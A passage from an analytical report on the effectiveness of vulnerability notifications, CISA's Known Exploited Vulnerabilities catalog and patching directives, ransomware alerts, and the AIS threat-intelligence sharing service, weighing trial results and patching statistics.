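| Stock and colleagues, 2017 campaign | Exposed Git folder | 6 weeks | 20.4–25.8% | 13.0% | 7 to 13 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2017 campaign | Outdated WordPress | 6 weeks | 15.8–17.7% | 14.2% | 2 to 4 |

In the cost-loss example, an added effect of two points would still bring the 10,000 hypothetical companies a net gain of $4.5 million. But most of the WordPress sites in these trials had far less to lose than those companies.

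The first reminder in the 2017 campaign seems to have helped a little. The warned Git sites were seven percentage points ahead of the control group after two weeks and eleven points ahead after four. The second reminder brought no further repairs, and Li and colleagues found no benefit from repeating a notice.

### Better addresses, letters and phone calls

If messages fail because they go to dead mailboxes or spam folders, better addresses and other channels should get more owners to respond. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, tested this on 1,359 operators of German websites that were leaking information by mistake. German law requires many sites to publish the name and address of the person responsible, and the researchers collected these details by hand. They randomly assigned operators to receive an email, a letter or no message (304 operators), sent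 no reminders, and counted repairs for one month in the summer of 2018.

Letters did much better than emails, raising the remediation rate by up to 25 percentage points. Collecting addresses by hand also helped. Fewer than 2% of the emails bounced, whereas half of the sites contacted through standard mailboxes in the 2016 campaign were unreachable. The study counted an operator as a success only once it had fixed every reported flaw on all its sites.

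The repairs were very easy. In almost nine cases out of ten, the leak was a test page showing details of the server's software, and the owner only had to delete it. The researchers deliberately chose such flaws so that fear of breaking the site would not deter owners from fixing them. Letters might achieve less where the repair takes a week of work. The trial also does not show why letters worked best. They avoid spam filters, but the university's letterhead may also make them easier to believe.

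Spam filtering could explain a good part of the gap. In the 2017 campaign, recipients opened 37% to 45% of the delivered emails at most mail providers but only 10% at Google, which handled nearly a third of successful deliveries. Stock and colleagues think that Google's filter caught many of the messages because of their content.

They then tried other ways of reaching some of the sites that had not reacted. They assigned each site a channel at random and could contact 364 sites through the assigned channel. About a quarter of those who received letters or phone calls about the Git folder opened the report. Nobody opened it after emails to 91 addresses collected by hand from the websites, in sharp contrast to the German trial. These owners had already ignored several emails, though, so they were much less likely than most to respond.

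The manual contact effort took about 60 hours and ended with 19 repaired sites, or about three hours per site, plus postage and telephone charges. Some of those sites would have been repaired anyway, but this part of the study had no control group to show how many. At $100 an hour, each repair would cost about $300 in labor, which is worth paying for a hospital's server but not for an abandoned blog. Stock and colleagues concluded that manual contact was not cost-efficient on a large scale. That is true for thousands of ordinary websites, but a sender with a short list of important defenders would have good reason to phone them.

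Notifying owners through channels they already use has had mixed results. An earlier study, which Stock and colleagues cite, found that contacting owners of hacked websites through Google's webmaster console made clean-up 50% more likely and shortened infections by 62%. In the HTTPS trial, messages through the same console did no better than email.

### Who sends the warning

Recipients often say they distrusted a notice because they had never heard of the sender, but changing the sender has rarely changed what recipients do. In a 2016 experiment that Hennig and colleagues describe, notices from an individual researcher, a university and an anti-malware organisation all worked better than no notice, but none worked better than the others. Proof of identity did not help in the 2017 campaign either, where an email with a valid digital signature led to repairs at 22.5% of the Git sites, compared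 with 25.8% for the same text unsigned.

Hennig and colleagues ran the most thorough trial, and a search for trials from 2024 to 2026 found none more recent. From April 2022 to November 2023 they notified the owners of 581 hacked German websites. The hacks redirected visitors arriving from a search engine to a fake shop or casino, but anyone who typed in the site's address saw nothing wrong. The emails came from a university, the owner's hosting company or the German government's response team. Each sender used three versions of the text: a neutral one, one that mentioned technical consequences such as the site being blocked, and one that mentioned damage to the site's reputation. Owners who had not reacted after two weeks got a reminder.

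After 56 days, 42% of the notified sites were clean. Neither the sender nor the version of the text made a statistically significant difference. Among 467 sites with a clear record, repair took an average of 40 to 42 days for each of the three senders and 52 days for sites from the 205-site control group. Sites that stayed compromised were counted as taking 56 days, which makes the gap look smaller than it would over a longer period.

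The comparison with the control group is weaker than in the other trials because assignment was only partly random. Hosting companies wrote to their own customers, and the researchers always warned schools, hospitals, doctors and lawyers. The averages for the three senders are also uncertain by four or five days either way, so the trial could have missed a modest advantage for one of them. Still, it rules out a large effect from putting a government's name at the top of an email. Only two of the emails bounced, but the owners who did nothing mostly said in interviews that they had overlooked the message or taken it for spam, so they probably didn't read it closely enough for the sender to matter.

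One trial did find a large difference when the sender had legal standing and cited the law. Hennig and colleagues recount that a team led by Maass wrote to German website owners who used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without anonymising visitors' internet addresses, which can breach European data-protection law. The share of owners who corrected the setting ranged from 33.9% to 76.3% across twelve combinations of sender, text and channel. Letters again did better than emails, and messages from a university's law group that cited the law did significantly better than messages from its computer scientists. A later study by Utz and colleagues also found that mentioning fines raised compliance.

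### Detail about the flaw and detail about the danger

Telling owners more about what is wrong usually helps. Li and colleagues got their best results when the email itself contained the detailed information, and Hennig and colleagues list five other studies that support this. Stock and colleagues found the opposite in one test. At the end of the 2016 campaign, they emailed full details to the control-group sites that were still vulnerable, and the WordPress owners among them made fewer repairs than those who had received a short email with a link. The difference may not be due to the extra detail, because the longer message contained more links, which may have set off more spam filters, and the researchers sent it a month later than the others.

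Telling owners more about the danger has been less effective. In their trial of letters and emails, Maass and colleagues included in half of the messages a description of how an attacker could use the leaked information, expecting it to motivate people. This description did not raise the remediation rate and in some cases lowered it. In the nameserver study, a website that demonstrated the flaw worked no better than a static message, partly because few recipients looked at it. In the HTTPS trial, making the possible consequences sound more or less severe had no effect. The reputational warnings in the German trial of 2022–23 made no significant difference either.

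None of these trials explains why. A vivid account of an attack makes a message longer and more like the scams that recipients have learned to delete. It may also not help people who are already worried but lack the time or skill to make the repair. Reducing the work involved is more promising. *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation* (Mirian, 2023) reports that notices redesigned to save system administrators effort raised the patching rate from 3% to 78%. That figure comes from a conference-style talk and deserves less weight than the trials, but a change of that size would be hard to attribute to chance alone.

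General warnings consist almost entirely of detail about the danger, and the trials give no reason to expect that making them more alarming would lead to more repairs.

### Information and compulsion

Besides notifying owners, some network operators quarantine vulnerable systems, isolating each one until its owner has fixed it. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a study from Delft University of Technology, examined this practice. Hennig and colleagues cite this study and a companion study as evidence that quarantine can raise remediation rates.

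Quarantine pressures owners to act, because they lose service and want it back. It also ensures that they notice the message and know it is genuine, because their connection has stopped working. Comparing quarantined customers with customers who heard nothing would therefore mix the effect of pressure with the effect of receiving a message. To isolate the effect of pressure, researchers need a third group that gets an email from the same company and keeps its connection.

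Threats without action have given inconsistent results. In the German trial of hacked sites, one hosting company's technical version threatened to suspend the site after a stated date. Owners who received the hosting companies' technical versions made no more repairs than those who received the neutral text. Pressure seems to have worked in the data-protection trial, where the law group could point to a real legal duty and half of the effort went into paper letters. The most likely explanation is that owners have to read and believe a threat, like any other content, before it can work, whereas actually cutting them off ensures that they notice and believe it.

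Notices can also put pressure on owners that the sender did not intend. During the 2016 campaign, some hosting companies passed on the researchers' notices and threatened to take the customer's site down if the flaw remained. For flaws that posed a limited risk to the owner, a sudden shutdown could easily have done more harm than the flaw itself. The researchers removed those sites from the study and contacted the companies to clear up the misunderstanding. Another hosting company threatened to sue the university.

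### How far the results carry over

Results differ between trials partly because researchers made different choices about whom to count. In the 2016 campaign, Stock and colleagues kept sites without a working address in the total, which lowers the rate but shows what a real mass mailing achieves. Maass and colleagues dropped operators whose address they could not find, as did Hennig and colleagues. Durumeric and colleagues excluded embedded devices, such as routers and printers, which made up 56% of the machines still vulnerable to Heartbleed. Their 12.7-point effect therefore applies to owners who could patch, and a warning sent to everyone with a vulnerable machine would have had a smaller effect.

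Most recipients ran small operations, such as local businesses, clubs, schools and personal sites. Large companies and utilities have security staff and may respond more readily, or may have fixed the flaw already. The evidence on them comes mainly from patching records, including those kept for CISA's direct alerts, rather than trials. The trials also measured repairs rather than attacks, so they cannot show how many break-ins the warnings prevented.

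Every message warned of a specific flaw, which the owner could nearly always fix by installing an update, changing a setting or deleting a file. No trial has tested a general warning, such as a notice that attackers have acquired a powerful new tool. If owners ignore most messages about flaws in their own websites, a general warning seems likely to prompt fewer of them to act, but this is an inference.

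Heartbleed offers the closest comparison, because the news reached nearly everyone before the emails did. Publicity may have been enough for the largest sites. All but five of the 100 most popular had patched within a day, and every vulnerable site in the top 500 had done so within two, although many of their operators would have learned of the flaw through professional channels anyway. The trial covered owners who still had unpatched machines after three weeks of headlines. All 17 who answered a short survey said they had known about Heartbleed and had already taken some action. Most often they had missed the machines on the researchers' list or did not control them directly. The email gave them the address of each machine that still needed a patch, which the headlines could not do.

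## Patching records after government lists, deadlines and direct alerts

The controlled trials mostly tested emails from strangers to people running small websites. Governments have stronger tools, since they can publish a list of flaws that commercial security software reads automatically, order their own agencies to patch by a set date, and contact an organisation when a ransomware attack on it seems to have begun. The records of what happened next cover far more systems than the trials did, including those of large companies and US federal agencies. But the main ones have no unwarned comparison group, so they show how fast organisations patch without showing how much of that speed comes from the warning.

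### How the KEV catalog works

CISA opened the KEV catalog in November 2021 to help agencies decide which software flaws to fix, because there were far more than they could handle. The US national database listed more than 160,000 publicly known flaws, each with an identification number called a CVE ID. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the catalog, attackers were publicly known to have exploited less than 4% of these flaws. The standard severity score doesn't identify the exploited flaws because it doesn't measure whether anyone is using them.

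CISA adds a flaw to the catalog if the flaw has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack, and owners have a clear way to fix it, such as an update from the software maker. The evidence comes from security companies, researchers, foreign governments, paid intelligence services and CISA's own daily searches. If CISA doubts a report, it waits for better evidence. Once satisfied, it aims to list the flaw within 24 hours. An old attack is enough to qualify, so a listed flaw may not be under attack now. The catalog has grown past 1,200 entries.

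For an owner who follows the cost-loss rule, a listing should raise the estimated probability of attack, because attackers have used this flaw and never use most others. It can also lower the cost of responding, because the entry includes instructions. But it doesn't give the chance that attackers will reach this particular owner. It also doesn't identify the owner's vulnerable machines, as the Heartbleed emails did, so owners need their own scanning tools to find them.

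CISA's directive required federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on the list, including those in systems that outside companies run for them. It did not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Agencies had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its CVE ID dated from before 2021, and CISA could shorten these periods in an emergency. An agency that couldn't patch a system in time had to take it off its network, and CISA granted no waivers.

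Enforcement of the order was limited. Agencies had to report their progress, and CISA sent a yearly account to senior officials, but agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The pressure was closer to an audit than to the quarantine that some network operators impose.

### Deadlines as short as three days

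On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced this order with *BOD 26-04* (2026). One reason it gave was that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. ExecutiveGov, a news site covering government, reports that the new directive also revoked an older one on internet-facing systems.

Under the old rules, whether a flaw was in the KEV catalog largely determined its deadline. The new deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives total or only partial control. CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE ID, and each agency determines internet exposure for itself. Automox, which sells patching software, says a machine counts as exposed unless the agency can show otherwise.

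*Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) reproduces the directive's 16 combinations. The table below rearranges them to show what a listing adds.

| Exposed to the internet | Attack can be automatic | Attacker gains | Deadline if listed | Deadline if unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
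| Yes | Yes | Partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

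A listing makes the requirement stricter in every row. It matters most for a machine inside the network with a flaw that allows automatic attacks and total control, where it cuts the deadline from 60 days to three. For the most dangerous flaws, in the top row, an agency now has only three days even without the evidence of an attack that the catalog requires.

Checking for intruders takes a defender much more work than installing an update. The check is meant for cases like the GL.iNet routers, where an owner could install the update and still have an intruder. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, summarises CISA's guidance on the check. Within two hours of a listing, an agency should work out whether it needs the check. Before applying the patch, it should then save evidence from the machine's memory, which is lost when the power goes off. A report on its findings is due within 72 hours.

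The directive also lets agencies postpone some patches. At one agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). If alert fatigue is a problem, permission to postpone most patches may help as much as the shorter deadline for the most urgent ones.

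Whether agencies can meet the deadlines is uncertain. Earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could currently meet a three-day deadline. CISA's Chris Butera said they should be able to, and that this was why the agency had not chosen a 24-hour deadline. The new timelines become compulsory on 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, so there is no compliance record yet.

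CISA has already set comparable deadlines for individual flaws. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The order came during a worldwide repair effort, so even if agencies patched very quickly, that would not show that the deadline was the cause.

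Even if agencies fully complied with the directive, attackers would still have some ways into their networks. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) explains that the directive focuses on the edge of the network because attackers who are already inside mainly use misconfigured systems and valid passwords, which patches do little to stop.

### What the large datasets count

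In a review of its own programmes, CISA says that organisations fix flaws listed in its catalog 3.5 times faster than unlisted ones. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning them from outside, published the same ratio in 2024. It also found that federal agencies met the catalog's deadlines more often than other organisations did. The ratio doesn't show how long attackers had to exploit the flaws. It would be the same if organisations fixed listed flaws in 10 days and unlisted ones in 35, or if they took 200 days and 700, which would leave systems exposed to listed flaws for more than six months.

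More recent figures are less encouraging. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures come from the 2026 edition of a yearly data breach study by Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes a post by two CISA officials that cites the study.

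The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished repairing, because only 26% were fully fixed, too few to calculate a median for the whole set. If so, the typical flaw was still not fully fixed when the count ended, which is worse than a six-week delay.

The largest set of records comes from the security vendor Qualys, whose *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyses more than a billion repairs of listed flaws at over 10,000 organisations from 2022 to 2025. Each record covers one flaw on one machine. The share of critical listed flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025, while the number of repairs per year grew from about 73 million to 473 million.

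In Qualys's data for 2025, about 85% of vulnerable machines were unpatched when CISA added the flaw to its catalog. After a week 63% were still unpatched, after three weeks about 33%, and after 90 days about 12%. The organisations in this data already use scanning tools, so they may well be more careful than average.

Qualys reports that 88% of machines were repaired within 90 days, while Verizon reports that only 26% of flaws were fully fixed. The gap may partly arise because Qualys counts machines and Verizon counts flaws. If a company has a flaw on ten machines, and each has an 88% chance of repair independent of the others, the chance that it repairs all ten is 0.88^10, or about 28%. A company can therefore patch most of its machines without fully fixing the flaw, and an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

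The match with Verizon's 26% is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it shows how much two valid measures can differ. Qualys worked with Verizon's research team on the 2026 edition, so the sources aren't fully independent, and their similar downward trends should not count as separate confirmations.

### Why listed flaws might be fixed sooner anyway

Because of CISA's listing conditions, listed flaws almost certainly differ from the rest. They are more dangerous on average, which is itself a reason to patch them. Much of CISA's evidence also comes from software makers' notices and security companies' reports, which their customers can read too. Because every entry must have a clear fix, the catalog leaves out flaws that owners cannot fix. Comparing listed flaws with all others therefore compares fixable flaws with a mixture of fixable and unfixable ones.

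Even when a patch exists, some products are much easier to update than others. Tenable, another security vendor, reports that owners take an average of 36 days to fix half of the remaining cases of a flaw on Windows systems, and 369 days on network appliances. If owners fix a constant share of the remaining cases each day, they fix about 44% of Windows cases within 30 days but only about 5% of appliance cases.

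Suppose that 90% of listed flaws affect Windows and 10% affect appliances, compared with 60% and 40% of unlisted flaws. After 30 days, owners will have fixed about 40% of the listed flaws and 29% of the unlisted ones. The 11-point gap comes entirely from the mix of products, since no owner in this example has read the catalog, but it could be mistaken for an effect of the catalog. The real catalog could just as easily contain more appliance flaws than average, and the mix of products would then hide part of the catalog's effect. A fair comparison needs listed and unlisted flaws in the same kind of product, with similar severity and patches of the same age.

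Timing can also make the catalog look less effective than it is. By the time CISA lists a flaw, the quickest owners may already have patched it. In Qualys's 2025 data, they had dealt with about 15% of machines by then. The remaining owners are slower on average, so their patching speed after the listing understates how quickly all owners would have responded to an earlier warning.

In the week after listing, the share of unpatched machines fell from 85% to 63%. Organisations repaired about a quarter of what was still open, which is fast compared with the trials. This does not show that listing sped up patching, because they might have been working just as fast the week before. If a maker released its patch three days before CISA listed the flaw, many companies would have been installing it anyway. A change of pace on the day of listing would be better evidence, particularly if flaws with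 equally new patches and no listing showed no such change.

The catalog may still have an effect. A ratio of 3.5 is large, and commercial tools that automatically flag listed flaws could plausibly change what people do. But the ratio probably overstates the catalog's effect because it also reflects other causes, and subtracting a guess at their contribution wouldn't measure that effect.

### The effect of an order on top of a warning

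Only federal agencies are required to patch the flaws on the list. The difference between their patching speed and that of private companies would show what an order adds to a warning only if the two groups would otherwise have patched at the same speed, which is doubtful. Agencies have a shared dashboard that marks listed flaws and a CISA service that scans their systems from outside. They also run different software and have different budgets.

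Bitsight compares agencies with everyone else, but agencies may patch faster even without an order. Comparing how both groups handle unlisted flaws can partly correct for this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agencies fix 70% of listed flaws within two weeks and companies fix 45%, a gap of 25 percentage points. If agencies also fix 50% of comparable unlisted flaws and companies fix 35%, agencies are 15 points ahead on flaws the order doesn't cover. Subtracting those 15 points leaves 10 as a better estimate of what the order adds.

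The ten-point estimate could still be too high. An agency under pressure to meet a deadline may take staff off other repairs, so that its rate for unlisted flaws falls from 55% to 50%. The calculation would then count five points as a gain from the order, when the agency had only moved effort from unlisted flaws to listed ones. That shift may be worthwhile if attackers prefer the listed flaws.

The estimate could also be too low, because private companies are not entirely free to ignore the list. Automox, which has a commercial interest in saying so, says that auditors and insurers began to use the list as a benchmark within a couple of years of its launch. Federal rules can also reach private companies through formal routes. The 2026 directive tells agencies to review their contracts for changes they may need. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, had planned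 to make stricter rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027, but concluded after the directive that CISA would not accept such slow adoption. If companies not bound by the directive patch because an insurer asks about the list, the gap between them and the agencies shrinks even though both are under compulsion.

The gap in patching speed between agencies and companies cannot measure the value of the warning itself, since both groups received it. If a list made everybody patch twice as fast, the gap might not change. A large gap would support issuing orders to organisations that a government can command, but it would not justify sending the same message to organisations that it can't.

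The new directive may allow a better test. When a listed flaw is on an exposed machine and attackers can't exploit it automatically, agencies have three days to fix it if it gives attackers total control and 14 days if it gives them partial control. Companies see the same listing but face neither deadline. Researchers could measure how much faster agencies patch total-control flaws than partial-control ones, then subtract the same difference at companies to account for everyone's greater worry about total control. The result would show how much the shorter deadline speeds up patching.

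CISA's other results don't separate these causes. CISA reports that agencies fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws between 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't estimate how many they would have fixed anyway. State, local, tribal and territorial governments that use its free scanning service had 31% fewer listed flaws exposed for longer than 45 days. The federal order didn't cover these governments, so this result looks closer to the effect of information alone. But they chose to join the service, and may have been improving their security in other ways.

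### Why repair rates can fall while effort rises

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of repairs that Qualys recorded grew about 6.5-fold, while the share of critical listed flaws repaired within a week fell from 44% to 37%. Both can happen if the number of flaws grows faster than the capacity to repair them. For example, a security team might repair 440 of 1,000 flaws in a week, or 44%. If it later repairs 2,220 of 6,000 in a week, it makes about five times as many repairs, but its rate falls to 37%.

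Qualys concludes that manual patching has reached a limit that more staff could not overcome. The records don't establish this, and Qualys sells automated alternatives. Qualys says that part of the 6.5-fold rise in repairs came from covering more organisations, so the typical company's workload may have risen less. Newly covered machines may also be harder to patch. In the earlier example, the 30-day rate fell from 40% to 29% because the mix shifted from mostly Windows systems to more appliances, although nobody patched more slowly.

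A count of repairs is a poor measure of effort. One automatic update can close a flaw on thousands of office computers overnight, while patching one factory controller may take a week of planning. If a company automates the easy repairs, its total rises sharply even if it fixes no more of the hard cases.

A falling rate also does not show that organisations have stopped listening to CISA, because that depends on what happened to the flaws it did not list. If the share of unlisted flaws repaired within a week had fallen from 30% to 15% over those years, the lead of listed flaws would have grown from 14 percentage points to 22. The catalog would then look more useful than before, because it would have protected the most urgent repairs while the others slowed. If the unlisted rate had stayed at 30%, the lead would have halved to seven points.

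Alert fatigue would also produce a falling rate. Each new entry competes with the others for the same people's attention, and a list of 1,200 flaws is less help in deciding what to fix first than a list of 100. The 2026 directive, with its wider range of deadlines, makes most sense as a response to that problem. But the records don't show whether people had tired of the alerts or had too much work to keep up with them.

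### Patches that arrive after the attackers

Faster patching reduces harm only if it comes before the attack, and a list of exploited flaws includes a flaw only after attackers have used it. When CISA wrote the 2021 directive, it said attackers had used 42% of known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three-quarters within 28 days. The standard two-week deadline therefore expired after the first attacks on at least half of these flaws.

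Qualys examined 52 well-known listed flaws for which it had the date of the first confirmed attack. Attackers exploited 26 of them before public disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. For 88% of the 52, the average organisation took longer to patch than attackers took to exploit the flaw. Working attacks on a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, circulated 110 days before disclosure. Organisations then took another 137 days on average to remove the flaw, and about 15% of vulnerable systems remained unpatched a year later.

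The 88% figure understates the value of patching. Qualys compares when the average organisation patched a flaw with when attackers first used it anywhere, but other organisations may be attacked later. If attackers reach another company three months later, a patch after three weeks still protects it. The 52 flaws were also those with the fullest records of attacks, which Qualys concedes may favour prominent cases.

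Averages also exaggerate how long a typical repair takes. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a toolkit for building business software, the average repair took 266 days, 5.4 times the median of about 49 days. A minority of machines that were forgotten or hard to patch accounts for most of the average. A better-worded listing would do little to get a forgotten machine patched, but a scan that finds the machine might help.

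### Direct alerts about ransomware

CISA searches the internet for devices with flaws that ransomware groups exploit and alerts their owners directly. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. In 2023 CISA sent warnings about 1,754 devices, and owners fixed or took offline 852 of them.

That is a rate of 49%, higher than in most of the controlled trials, probably because the warnings were specific and serious. But CISA had no comparison group. If owners would have dealt with 30% of the devices over the same period anyway, the warnings added 19 percentage points, or about 326 devices. If they would have dealt with 45%, the warnings added under four points, or 63 devices. Unwarned owners in the trials fixed between 2% and 27%, which supports the larger estimate, but those flaws were different and owners had different lengths of time to fix them.

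A government can also attach an order to a direct alert. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Binding Operational Directive* (2026) applies to state agencies that receive a report of a flaw on a public-facing system. They have seven days, unless the report sets a different deadline, to patch the system, disconnect it, ask for an extension or formally accept the risk. An agency can therefore comply without fixing anything, so a count of replies would overstate the number of repairs. The rule does make it harder to overlook the message, and overlooking the message was the most common reason for inaction among the German website owners.

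CISA's pre-ransomware notifications go out at a later stage, when an attack seems to be in its early stages but the criminals have not yet encrypted anything. CISA has used tips from researchers to send these warnings to organisations since March 2023. It had sent more than 3,300 by the time of its review, over 2,100 of them in 2024. The cost-loss rule favours acting on them, because the probability of serious harm is high and an organisation that acts within hours can still prevent most of it.

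CISA says early alerts prevented encryption at at least 154 healthcare organisations in 2023, and that the programme as a whole has probably saved hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. It doesn't explain how it reached either figure. CISA may well have based the first on knowledge of individual cases, but "prevented" implies that the attackers would otherwise have succeeded. Some would have failed or given up, and some victims would have noticed the intruders themselves.

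The savings are the product of four numbers. These are the number of notices sent, the share of attacks that would have ended in encryption without a notice, the share of those that the notices stopped, and the cost of recovering from each attack. Only the first is public. If 30% of the attacks would have ended in encryption, notices stopped 50% of those, and each recovery costs $1 million, then 3,300 notices saved about $500 million. With 10%, 20% and $500,000, they saved $33 million. With 60%, 70% and $2 million, they saved $2.8 billion. CISA's range could be right, but it is wide because differences in the three unknown numbers compound.

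Even the lowest of these totals comes to $10,000 per notice, which would probably cover the cost of passing on a tip. So the programme may be worth running, although nobody has established how much it saves. CISA could narrow the range by recording when each organisation read its notice and whether its systems were later encrypted. It could then compare organisations that saw the notice within hours with those that missed it for several days, allowing for the likelihood that those that respond quickly are also better defended.

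## Audits and measurements of threat-intelligence sharing

CISA sends each ransomware notice to one organisation, after an attack on it seems to have begun. Threat-intelligence sharing is meant to work earlier and to protect many defenders at once. One victim publishes the traces of an attack, and other organisations' security systems load them automatically, so nobody has to open an email, the step where most warnings failed in the controlled trials. But most of the evidence covers how much information people share. Far less of it covers whether defenders use that information, and hardly any covers whether it prevents harm.

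### How one attack can help block the next

Suppose criminals email a hospital's staff a link to a fake login page. The security team spots it and records three indicators: the page's web address, the internet address of the server behind it, and the fingerprint of a file the page installs. The team writes these in a standard format, usually STIX, and uploads them to a sharing service. Other hospitals' systems fetch the indicators and add them to their mail filters and firewalls. When the criminals send the same link to a second hospital, its filter blocks the message. If someone there has already clicked the link, a search of old network logs will show it.

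Sharing an indicator works only if it arrives in time. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, by Jin, Kim and colleagues, cites research showing that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours. Suppose the fake page also lasts 24 hours and catches victims at a steady rate. If the first hospital takes 12 hours to find and publish the address, and the others take another six hours to load it, sharing can protect at most a quarter of the people the page would have caught.

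Coverage also depends on someone seeing the attack and sharing it, the next target subscribing, and the attackers reusing something, such as a web page or server. If they attack one hospital and then build a new page on a new server for the next, the second hospital's filter has nothing to match.

Defenders who are warned about an internet address also need to know what it was used for, when, and how sure the sender is. Attackers rent servers and hijack ordinary websites, so an address that was dangerous last month may now belong to a harmless business. A company that blocks it may cut off its own customers.

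A count of shared indicators doesn't show whether defenders loaded them into their security tools. Even a record that they did doesn't show that the indicators prevented harm, because attackers may never have used them again.

### The rise and fall of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's main sharing service is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA has offered free since 2016. It passes indicators between government agencies, companies and foreign partners in real time, and removes the name of the organisation that supplied them. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, audits AIS every two years, and the yearly figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The figures include some "defensive measures", such as detection methods,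 as well as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators fell by 93%. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* gives the reasons the inspector general found in 2024. A key federal agency had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, and in May 2022 it paused its efforts to promote the service without explaining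 why. One major organisation learned of AIS only through its own research.

That agency, which had supplied about nine million indicators, seems to account for most of the fall in indicators. If those nine million were part of the 9.9 million shared in 2021, everyone else contributed about 0.9 million that year and 0.8 million the next. The fall in participants is a separate problem and mostly happened in 2021, before CISA paused its promotion.

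The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one source, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the yearly total probably includes the same indicators twice. Without the platform, the total for 2024 would have been about 1.5 million.

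Even the peak figure is uncertain. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not confirm CISA's count for 2019 or 2020. CISA's staff had to ask contractors to query the databases, and the documents CISA gave the auditors were incomplete and contradicted one another.

The number of participants is also an imperfect measure of how many companies AIS reaches. Some participants are industry centres that pass indicators on to their members, and some companies receive AIS data through commercial security products. Losing one participant could affect one company or hundreds.

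Supporters of sharing nevertheless treat volume as a sign of success. The law firm WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) cites 12 million indicators shared with private entities in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. The inspector general's total for 2017 is much higher, perhaps because it includes sharing with federal agencies. By the time WilmerHale published its figures, the yearly total had fallen by 93% from its 2020 peak and then recovered largely because of one contributor.

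AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. If an attack costs its victim $1 million, AIS would pay for itself by preventing 12 a year across all the organisations that receive its data. That seems a small number, but none of the audits establishes whether AIS prevents that many. In September 2025 the inspector general recommended that CISA weigh the service's costs against its benefits. CISA agreed, and expected to do so by 30 June 2026.

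### The law behind the sharing

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about attacks, including legal risk and the chance that competitors will use their information without sharing any in return. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", but separate from the agency CISA) is meant to reduce the legal risk. It protects companies that share indicators under its rules from certain lawsuits, exempts the sharing from antitrust law and keeps commercial information confidential.

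The Act is in force until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, after which it lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February, President Trump signed a retroactive extension to 30 September, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding measure then extended it to 11 December.

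The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate has not. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain after the November elections. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

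Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared. This is weak evidence that the Act is unnecessary, because companies may have kept sharing in the expectation that Congress would renew it. A permanent expiry might have a larger effect, but even a large fall in sharing would not show how much protection defenders had lost.

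### What the public feeds contain

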